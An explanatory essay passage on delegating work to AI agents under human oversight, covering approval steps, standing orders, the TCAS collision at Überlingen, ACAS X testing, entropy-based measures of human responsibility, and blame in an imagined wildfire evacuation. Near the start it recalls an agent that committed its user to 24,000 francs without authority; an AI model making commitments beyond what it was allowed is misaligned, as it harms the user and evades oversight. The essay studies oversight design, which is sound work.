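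Software can check limits like these on spending or scope in a fraction of a second, so checking them adds almost no delay in an emergency. But the limits have to cover the right actions. A limit on Heyneman's bank card would not have stopped the agent from promising 24,000 francs in a message. He would have needed a limit on what it could agree to in his name. Limits that are too tight also cause delays, because an agent that may hire two extra minibuses but needs three has to stop and ask.

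Yao proposes requiring a person to confirm any high-risk step before the agent takes it, including any step that is irreversible or affects third parties. This would have worked well in Davos, because the agent could have waited until Heyneman woke up. In an evacuation, nearly every step affects third parties and many are irreversible, so the same rule would require approval for almost every alert. If each approval delayed the evacuation by 30 seconds, 20 approvals would use up the ten minutes the agents had saved. The commander might therefore require approval only for changing the road and for leaving anyone behind.

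A request may wait longer for the commander's attention than it takes to read, for example if the commander is on the radio when it arrives. This delays the evacuation only if other steps depend on the answer, so a well-designed agent would ask early and continue with other work. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the agent does if the commander doesn't reply. Going ahead after two minutes treats silence as consent, but continuing to wait may leave cars standing in front of a burning bridge. Braga and colleagues propose measuring the time to approval as one of the drawbacks of human oversight, but their design is only a concept and they have no figures yet.

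Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already require approval for some commands and network requests. Yao points out that these approval steps respond to technical risks but may miss legal or financial ones. For example, a message accepting a sponsorship is technically no more dangerous than one asking about hotel rooms. Yao also doubts that a single permission at set-up is much of a safeguard for an agent that keeps running.

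Automatic stops are the fastest safeguard, as Knight's disconnected limit shows, but restarting can be slow. A trading firm can usually stop trading while it investigates, but stopping an evacuation leaves people on the road. Designers therefore have to specify what state the agents leave behind, such as green lights out of town and a police officer in charge of the barriers. If the handover takes four minutes, every false alarm causes a four-minute delay, so a stop that triggers too easily could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

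*Standing orders* are instructions people agree on beforehand for situations they can foresee. The town might decide that if the bridge closes with less than 20 minutes left, everyone still in town goes to the school. The agents can apply this order in seconds without asking anyone, and the choice is still a human one because people made it the previous winter. Agreeing on this order might have taken three long meetings, but the care home's staff and the residents could attend. Similarly, some aircraft already pull up automatically when they are about to hit the ground.

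In *Losing the Loop*, an opinion piece about military AI, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how human judgement moves into design and policy as systems become more autonomous. They worry about losing deliberation at the moment of action, and want mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. They also recommend deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These recommendations conflict in a wildfire, where risk is high and time is short. Standing orders ease the conflict by letting people do some of the deliberation in advance.

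Like rehearsed plans, standing orders cover only the situations somebody anticipated, and they go out of date. Knight's forgotten function was in effect a standing order that nobody had cancelled. A town could make every order expire after a year unless someone renews it. The renewals would take an afternoon each winter.

### The case for bounded delegation

With these safeguards, delegation could give the commander more control over the important choice than working without agents would. A commander without agents has 20 minutes and may spend some of that time settling questions about minibuses and barriers. Using agents increases the time to 30 minutes. If a more careful order takes an extra minute and three approvals take 30 seconds each, the commander still has 27 and a half minutes to choose between the two roads and the school.

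Supervision may also be easier than when the AI recommends and people act. A commander who receives a recommendation has to judge whether River Road is the best choice, which may take longer than the time available. If the commander has already chosen River Road, the main task is to check whether the agents are following the order. A camera on Ridge Road can partly show this at a glance, without relying on the agents' own reports.

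Human crews also make mistakes, so they are an imperfect standard for judging agents. A tired dispatcher can send a minibus to the wrong street, and a driver who is afraid of the bridge can turn up Ridge Road without telling anyone. Agents that cannot open Ridge Road would at least prevent one of the worst mistakes.

The time savings in this argument come from an invented fire, and the savings in a real one could be smaller. Approvals may tire a commander as well as delay the agents, since taking part raised users' mental load in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment. The argument is also weaker if the situation changes. If the wind turns at minute 50, the commander has to make a new choice about roads that the agents have been managing for 20 minutes. The commander could prepare for this by personally handling a small part of the operation, such as the radio link to the officer at the bridge,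 even if an agent could do it faster.

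## Whose instruction counts when the machine and a human disagree?

Drivers on River Road need to know whose instruction to follow if the officer at the bridge contradicts the agents' plan. Aviation has had a rule for a similar conflict for about twenty years. When two airliners are about to collide, software takes the strategic role by choosing whether each should climb or descend, and the pilots take the operational role by carrying out that choice within seconds. The software's choice overrides the air traffic controller's instructions.

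### How TCAS picks a manoeuvre

The software is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which large airliners carry worldwide. It works independently of controllers on the ground. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to track each one's distance and altitude. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. The result, called *tau*, is roughly the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Two jets that are 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau of 60 seconds.

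When tau gets short, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger persists, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". The pilot has about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, typically a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. If each does so at 1,500 feet a minute, the vertical gap between them grows by 1,200 feet in 24 seconds, whereas it wouldn't grow if both climbed or both descended at that rate.

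The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent but would also cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. A pilot who hears an advisory cannot tell whether following it would cause one of these, so the case for obeying rests on the overall reduction.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers to Barcelona were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes several safeguards that had already failed. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and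 the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. As his message ended, almost eight seconds after it began, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A copilot in the Tupolev said the system was saying "climb", but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order and gave the wrong position for the Boeing. The Tupolev kept descending, and the Boeing's crew also descended, following TCAS. They reported their descent by radio, but a call from a third aircraft overlapped with the report, which the controller didn't take in. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

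The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. A rule of precedence is therefore useful partly because it makes everyone follow the same source, even if that source is only slightly better than the alternative.

There were also good reasons to prefer TCAS. It had coordinated both aircraft, whereas the controller had given an order to only one and was not automatically told that TCAS had issued advisories. The controller's radar refreshed every 12 seconds and would have shown the Boeing's descent clearly only eight seconds before the collision.

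The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" in a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as among the most important tools for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. It listed "climb, climb" as a recommendation but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. According to BFU, ICAO had published a clear note about contrary manoeuvres, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications.

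Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS. Albright also describes a near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The danger was therefore known 17 months before Überlingen.

### What changed afterwards

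Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of what a controller said before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory, even when obeying it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's documents now state that pilots should follow every advisory unless the aircraft's safety is at risk, according to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. Once a pilot has reported an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. This procedure, which ICAO published before BFU finished its report, works only if the controller hears the pilot.

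Engineers also changed the software. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft that descend together may never meet that condition. The next version can detect that one crew isn't complying and reverse the advisory to the crew that is.

Engineers proposed this change in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) and an FAA centre ran simulations to find its limits. The new standard followed in 2008. According to FAA slides, ICAO's deadline for refitting existing aircraft was January 2017, more than 14 years after the collision. When every airliner depends on the same software, a fault affects all of them until a correction arrives to protect them.

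### A successor that no pilot could read

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes its logic as difficult to modify. James Kuchar explains in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that TCAS also gives false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often than in the 1980s.

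With its successor, ACAS X, designers instead specify what they want to avoid and how likely various events are, and a computer works out the advice. They use probabilities because sensors are imprecise and pilots respond differently, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012).

The designers first describe each situation with a few numbers, such as the difference in height, both vertical speeds and the time left until the aircraft pass. For each possible advisory, they estimate how likely the situation is to develop in each direction over the next second. They also assign costs, with a very high cost for a collision and small costs for disturbing the crew. The computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, using a method called *dynamic programming*:

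C(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × C(s′) ]

Here C(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that advisory a in situation s leads to situation s′. For each advisory, the computer adds the immediate cost to the average cost of what may follow, and stores the total.

Suppose the designers set a penalty of 10,000 points for a collision and one point for an alert. If flying on carries a collision risk of one in 1,000, its average penalty is ten points. If climbing reduces the risk to one in 10,000, its average penalty is two points, one for the remaining risk and one for the alert, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If flying on carried a risk of only one in 20,000, its average penalty would be half a point, less than the penalty for an alert, so the system would stay silent. By setting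 the penalties, the designers decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision, years before a pilot hears the advice.

The results fill tables with millions of entries. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation, compares all the actions the pilot could take and chooses the best one, according to the computing centre MGHPCC. A pilot with five seconds to respond cannot find out why it chose that action. The same was true of its predecessor, TCAS, so ACAS X is no more opaque to pilots. The change matters more to engineers. They could read the old rules, but they can find the reason for an entry in the new tables only by examining the calculation behind it, so they have to rely more on testing.

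### What testing and proof established

Developers have run ACAS X through billions of virtual flight hours, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*. Such simulations can measure how often the system prevents a collision, causes one or disturbs a crew unnecessarily. But even a very large simulation can miss a rare failure, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated encounters are.

*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) uses a different method, which calculates the chance of an outcome across all the paths in a mathematical model instead of sampling some of them. This can uncover rare combinations, but only those that the model includes.

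Computer scientists have also used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to work out the positions in which an advisory is safe. They proved that the aircraft will not collide from those positions if both aircraft and the pilot behave as assumed. When they compared this result with an early version of the ACAS X tables, they found advisories that conflicted with the theorem. Engineers can use these conflicts to decide which entries to examine, but a conflict doesn't show that the advisory would have caused a collision, since there may have been no safe option left. The proof does not show that the whole system is safe, and it does not apply if the pilot responds too late.

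### How often pilots obey

Pilots often respond to TCAS advisories too late or too weakly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the industry's standard method, pilots were correctly following 38% of them after eight seconds and 55% of the longer ones after 12 seconds.

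The standard method of measuring compliance can be unfair to pilots. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to climb at 1,500. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then pulls up at the expected rate will be climbing at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds, and will be counted as not complying. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which compares pilots' responses with what they could have achieved in the time. Measured this way, compliance after eight seconds rose to 55%, and a further 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction but too slowly.

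The two methods also give different estimates of outright disobedience. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the controllers' federation IFATCA, cites the study's finding that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think the standard method may over-count these cases. For advisories to climb or descend, their second method puts opposite responses at around 5%. Correct compliance with those advisories was still no higher than 33% by either method.

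EUROCONTROL's earlier survey of pilots, which drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries, helps explain why. By its estimate, pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. That is far lower than the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who respond weakly may believe they have complied. In 59 of the 131 reasons given, the pilot had seen the other aircraft and avoided it by eye. In another 20, the advisory ended before the pilot could act, and in 14 the aircraft was close to the ground. Only six pilots cited distrust of the system, and only five cited a contrary instruction from a controller.

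The kind of conflict that led to Überlingen therefore seems to be an uncommon reason for disobedience now. More often, pilots disobey because they think they have better information. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, but the BFU concluded that nobody could have judged its height or path reliably by eye in the dark.

Practice may help pilots follow advisories. In a simulator study, Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 59% of pilots who had failed to follow an advisory reported that their simulator sessions warned them when one was coming, compared with 46% of those who had followed one. This is only a correlation, but advisories in real flights come without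 such a warning.

### Letting the aircraft fly the manoeuvre

Another remedy is to take the operational role away from the pilot as well. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, or guides a pilot who flies it by hand. EUROCONTROL identified this function as the only safeguard available to the crew that could limit the harm when pilots don't follow advisories correctly. But Pritchett and Fleming found that while automatic responses increased full compliance overall, they greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, possibly because pilots took over when the aircraft began to climb towards the danger.

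The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in American F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't pull up by the last safe moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself. The US Air Force has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

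No advisory could have helped an unconscious pilot, which is a strong argument for automatic action. But the number of saves doesn't show how often the system acts unnecessarily. Its designers tried to keep such cases rare by making it wait until a competent pilot would almost certainly have acted, and they let the pilot override it. Waiting also leaves the pilot in control until there is very little left to decide. The wildfire equivalent would be a barrier that closes by itself when flames reach the bridge, which is a much smaller task than choosing the road.

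### Would the rule work in a wildfire?

A pilot can reasonably obey TCAS without understanding it because other people have already done most of the checking. The task is narrow, the options are few and everyone on both aircraft wants the same result. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the aircraft can return to its old height a minute later. People still disagree about where the system should apply. TCAS and ACAS X suppress advisories below certain heights, because a descent near the ground could be fatal. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) described a bill that would require the FAA to evaluate changes to those limits. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, objects that evaluating the "feasibility" of lower limits falls short of its recommendations.

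The choice between the two roads also has few options, but it differs in almost every other way. The commander cannot call 900 people back after a false alarm as easily as a pilot can return to the original altitude, and the residents don't share the risks equally. The commander also has 18 minutes to check, which is enough time to phone the bridge. A rule requiring the commander to obey the software would waste that time.

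Testing is also harder. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial advisories in nine million flight hours, a large sample of real cases from a single year. A town may see one serious fire in a generation, and engineers can predict how an airliner will climb much better than how 900 frightened people will drive. The town could still copy an early stage of TCAS testing. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the system running but its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers monitored its performance. A fire service could run its software with the advice hidden during real fires and exercises across a whole region, then compare the advice with what happened.

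A rule about whose instruction comes first would be more useful for the people carrying out the evacuation. If phones direct drivers south while a police officer waves them north, half may go each way and meet on the single-lane bridge. In the air, pilots follow TCAS because it has fresh information and has coordinated both aircraft. On River Road, drivers should follow the officer over the phone because the officer can see the bridge and may be in radio contact with the commander.

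The town could also adopt aviation's distinction between refusing an instruction and doing the opposite. A pilot may decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but must not manoeuvre against it, because the other crew is relying on the pilot not to. The officer could hold traffic at the bridge without asking, but would need the commander's approval to send it up Ridge Road, where fire engines might be coming down.

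### Would it work in a trauma room?

A trauma room is more like the cockpit. Whether to give a child blood is a narrow question, the whole team wants the child to survive, and large hospitals see enough patients to test a system properly. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians who always followed the simulated AI would have been right 75% of the time, while those who saw its advice were right roughly 60% of the time. The experiment shows that keeping the final decision with an expert can make results worse when the software is good enough. But the researchers set the AI's error rate themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that following a real system would help.

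The rule should also depend on how easily the team can reverse an action. Staff can return unused blood to the fridge within the permitted time, but a surgeon cannot undo brain surgery. A hospital with a well-tested system might therefore let its recommendation trigger blood delivery immediately, but leave decisions about transfusion and surgery to the doctors.

Staff would also need protection when they obeyed the machine. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that "fear of later FAA scrutiny" can make crews reluctant to follow an advisory. It adds that a crew that doesn't respond effectively becomes responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. A pilot who leaves an assigned height to follow TCAS has done what the rules require, and the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre.

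A hospital that told its staff to obey an AI would have to promise not to blame them when the advice was wrong, and somebody else would have to answer for the error. After the Überlingen collision, flight recorders let investigators reconstruct, to the second, what each crew heard and did, and engineers used the findings to change the software. A hospital would need comparable records, and someone with the authority to change or withdraw the system after a mistake.

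## How much of the outcome does the human decide?

A pilot who always obeys TCAS has no influence on whether the aircraft climbs or descends. A commander who may reject the software's advice formally has the strategic role, but has no more influence than that pilot if they never reject it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to calculate the human share of the outcome, which they treat as a measure of causal responsibility. Their model follows information through the four functions, from acquiring it to acting on it. The human share is the part of the final action that could not be predicted from everything the machine did.

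### Counting uncertainty in bits

The model uses *entropy*, a number for how uncertain a result is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because everyone knows how it will land. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will nearly always be right. To calculate entropy, one multiplies the probability p of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, then adds up the products:

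H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

For a person who receives a recommendation and then acts, the human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action is independent of the recommendation, because all of it remains.

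Suppose software advises on many wildfires. It recommends evacuation in half of them and sheltering in the other half, and the commander follows both recommendations equally often. The commander then evacuates in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the share equals H(Z|Y). If the commander follows 99% of recommendations, the calculation is:

Resp(Z) = 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08

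At 95%, the two terms are about 0.070 and 0.216, which add up to 0.29.

| Recommendations followed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

A commander who rejects one in 20 of the software's recommendations has a human share of 0.29, because the possibility of rejection makes every action harder to predict. The human share is therefore not the same as the percentage of cases in which the commander overrules the software.

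If the commander chooses unaided and AI agents only carry out the choice, there is no recommendation to predict the action from, so the commander's share is 1. But the share depends on what counts as the action. Suppose the commander picks one of two roads, and the agents independently pick one of four orders in which to empty the streets, with all options equally likely. The whole action then has 3 bits of uncertainty, and the agents settle 2 of them, so the commander's share drops to a third. Entropy depends only on the number of alternatives and their probabilities, not on how many lives are at stake in each choice.

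### What the model predicts

To predict a person's share before anyone uses a system, Douer and Meyer had to make assumptions about how people judge. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assume the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, weighs errors as its designers do and has separate information.

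The model's results depend mainly on how well the operator and the machine can tell targets from non-targets. This ability, called *detection sensitivity*, is measured as the distance between the average reading for a target and the average for a non-target, in standard deviations. A judge who leans towards neither answer is right about 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1, and 87% with a sensitivity of 2.3.

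When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. The human share is 40% to 60% when the two are equally good. It is 60% to 80% when they are equally poor, because the machine's advice is then hardly worth using. A high human share can therefore mean that neither can judge the situation well.

The operator's share also rises if the designers weighed the possible errors very differently from the operator. It can reach 40% to 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. In the wildfire, the designers might have treated a needless evacuation as almost as bad as a late one. A commander who thinks a late evacuation is much worse has good reason to discount a recommendation to shelter, even if the software predicts fires much better than any person.

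In the model, approving an action and being able to veto it can give the same human share, because the operator has the same information and the final word in both arrangements. Douer and Meyer note that this holds only if one ignores time. Suppose a commander agrees with every recommendation but doesn't answer before the deadline in a fifth of fires. If the software acts unless the commander objects, its recommendation determines every action and the human share is 0. If the software needs approval, no order goes out in a fifth of the fires. The share is then 0.72 bits divided by 1.52, or 0.47, even though the commander's only effect on the outcome was failing to answer in time.

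### Calculated, measured and felt influence

Real people may use advice less rationally than the model assumes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed a system's verdict. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the system was. The students did 50 practice trials with each system and then 50 more, and the researchers calculated the human share from the choices in the second 50.

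| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was furthest off for less accurate students using an accurate system. They should have followed the system nearly always, but they overestimated their own ability and contributed almost half of the outcome. Their influence made the decisions worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the system's verdict.

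A second experiment, with 30 students, used a system that missed almost no defects but wrongly flagged 65% of the good items. The students' measured share was 85%, against a calculated 73%. With an equally sensitive system that weighed errors as the students did, their measured share was 43%, against a calculated 12%. Across the six group averages from both experiments, the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so they rose together almost perfectly, even though they differed by 34 percentage points in one group.

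The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their ratings closely followed the measured shares (correlation 0.94), but depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. If the same is true of commanders, one with impressive software may feel uninvolved even after rejecting its advice several times.

People who watch a task may judge human influence differently from those doing it. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the same kind of task while 30 others observed them. On a seven-point scale, those doing the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings differed less between the two systems, at 4.2 and 3.1.

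Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a larger disagreement at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one such alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90% of the time. The sensor is so much more reliable that, after an alert, a tank they believe to be full is still almost certainly empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, while climbing to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. The best policy is therefore to flush after every alert, which makes the operator's calculated share zero.

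The researchers asked five employees, each with a different job, about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The control-room operator thought the person in the case bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor and two managers held that person fully responsible. The supervisor pointed out that the person could have called the colleague who had filled the tank half an hour earlier.

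The calculation had left out this option. An operator who suspects the tank is full has about a 0.22% chance of being right, so flushing it carries an expected loss of about 11 shekels. That doesn't justify a climb that costs 750 shekels, but it might justify a one-minute phone call. The zero therefore depends partly on which actions the researchers allowed the operator to take. The study also had only five respondents, all from one factory, so it can't show how common the managers' view is.

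In an independent experiment, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026, *Don't blame me*) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one. People with only one action felt less morally responsible for a crash, but those with two, four and six did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

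The entropy measure would give a more gradual decline. If all six actions were equally likely beforehand and people picked at random from those the AI left, the human share would be 100% with six options, 77% with four, 39% with two and 0% with one. These are not the participants' real shares, because they had reasons for their choices. Feeling morally responsible also differs from estimating one's influence. But the experiment suggests that a commander who sees two plans out of 300 could feel fully in charge after the software has done most of the choosing.

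### What the share leaves out

The measure captures how far the action is independent of the machine, not how well the person judged. A commander who ignores the AI and tosses a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends has a share of 0, because the recommendation still predicts the action perfectly. The share is also 0 for a commander who spends 18 minutes checking each recommendation and agrees every time, and for one who approves them all unread. Douer and Meyer's predictions exclude the coin-tosser by assuming a rational person, but a share measured from real behaviour does not.

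Two commanders who each reject one recommendation in 20 can also have the same share of 0.29, even if one rejects recommendations at random and the other rejects only plans that abandon the care home. To tell them apart, a town would have to record whether each rejection led to a better decision.

The predictions also assume that the person and the machine have separate information. A commander who checks the software's forecast against the same wind reading the software used may add less than the model predicts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who count shared evidence twice because they treat an AI's advice as independent of their own knowledge. A reviewer in Minab might have done this with the outdated file.

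The measure also needs many cases under stable conditions. If a commander follows the software in all of 20 exercises, the measured share is 0. But a commander who rejects 14% of recommendations, and whose true share is 0.58, would have about a 5% chance of producing the same record. Real fires are rarer than exercises, and the commander and the software may both change between them. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles, and testing how much it changes under other assumptions.

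The measure doesn't account for time. Douer and Meyer left this to future work in 2018 and again in 2023, when they proposed looking at how fast information reaches people and how much they can process. Until someone does this, a town could run exercises that allow 2, 10 and 18 minutes for the decision and calculate a separate share for each. If the share fell from 0.5 to 0.1 as the time got shorter, the town would know roughly how little time makes the commander's approval a formality.

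### When a single decision goes wrong

An average share cannot show how much someone influenced one particular decision. Douer and Meyer (2023) agree that entropy is no use for a single event and offer two other measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. The first estimates how much the person's own information contributed to what a rational person would have believed at the time. The second estimates how reasonable the action was, given that belief.

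In their example, an alarm sounds. The probability of real danger is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the operator's observations alone, and 8% based on both. Because 8% is much closer to the operator's estimate than to the alarm's, the human share of the information is 79%. The operator dismisses the alarm, but the danger turns out to be real. The dismissal still scores 100% for reasonableness on the second measure, because it had the higher expected value.

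This is a useful answer to anyone who would judge a decision only by its result. However, the reasonableness rating for any action other than the best one depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In this example, obeying the alarm had an expected value of −8.4 points, compared with 7.6 for dismissing it, and was rated almost 0% reasonable. Dividing every payoff by ten changes nothing about the situation, but it makes the same action 20% reasonable. Dividing by 100 makes it 85% reasonable. An inquiry could therefore use the measure to identify the best action, but should not read much into the percentage for any other.

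Other researchers start by asking whether someone could have prevented the outcome. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) separates outcomes that the human or the AI could have avoided from those that neither could. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility among several agents using the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds across every order in which the agents could join the group.

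Suppose the commander's refusal would have had an 80% chance of preventing a disaster on River Road, a refusal by the officer at the bridge 40%, and both refusals together 88%. The commander adds 80 points if counted first and 48 if counted second, an average of 64. The officer adds 40 or 8, an average of 24. A commander who had approved every recommendation for years would have an entropy share of 0 but still get the larger Shapley share, because refusing was possible. We can't tell from either number whether low influence excuses a person. The Shapley calculation is easy, but an inquiry would first have to estimate the 80% and the 40% by working out what would have happened if the commander or the officer had refused.

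## Who should answer for a bad outcome, and whom do people blame?

When an approval leads to deaths, whether a commander deserves blame depends on what they knew and whether they had a fair chance to act differently, as well as how much influence they had.

Suppose that in the wildfire, the software recommends River Road, puts the care home last and allows ten minutes to load its 40 residents. The commander approves the plan at minute 12. Loading takes 25 minutes because many residents use wheelchairs, and four people die when the last minibus is caught in the fire.

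An inquiry finds that the developer tested the software only on people who could walk to a car, and said so in the manual. The contractor that connected the software to the town's systems left that warning off the commander's screen. The fire authority had never rehearsed an evacuation of the care home. A crew leader at the home saw at once that ten minutes was too short, but assumed the commander had allowed for it.

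### Five candidates for blame

In a chapter on civilian harm by military teams of humans and AI, Devitt (2022) sets out conditions for moral blame. The person must understand the situation, be able to intervene, and be free to decide. Ignorance normally excuses people, unless they kept themselves from finding out. Someone who foresees harm and does nothing is reckless, and someone who fails to consider a probable harm is negligent.

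The commander, who had the strategic role, was free to reject the plan. The software was opaque, so the commander could not find out how it had arrived at ten minutes. But they didn't need to know that to check the figure, because the care home's manager could have corrected it by phone and there were eight minutes left to call. Opacity therefore excuses the commander for not knowing how the software worked, but not automatically for failing to ask about the care home. Whether that failure is excusable depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed 30 estimates and each took a minute to check, the commander could have checked only eight, and nothing marked the ten-minute estimate as doubtful.

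The crew leader, who had an operational role, knew the most about the loading and had a radio. That is a fairly strong case for blaming the leader, but a weaker one if the town had taught its crews to follow the plan and keep the radio channel clear.

The fire authority had years to act, and could have timed the loading on any quiet afternoon without understanding the software. The software's opacity is almost no excuse, because an organisation can test what a system does even when nobody can explain why it does it.

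Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call people like the contractor *integrators* and argue that investigators tend to overlook them, because it is common to blame either "design faults" or "user error". Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises on whether to go to war, but the job is similar elsewhere. Integrators tell developers how people will use the system and make sure that users can interpret what it displays. In one of the paper's examples, the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway in 1942, which helped American codebreakers work out where the attack would come. Müller and colleagues think that better user training would have prevented this. In the wildfire, the contractor had the crucial warning and removed it, despite being under no time pressure.

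The developer disclosed the limit, but that was probably not enough, because it could likely have expected towns with care homes to buy the product. It could have made the software refuse to estimate loading times for people the developer had never tested.

Several people are to blame in this case, and the arguments are strongest against those who had the most time. The philosophical dispute is about cases in which everyone behaved well.

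### Can it be nobody's fault?

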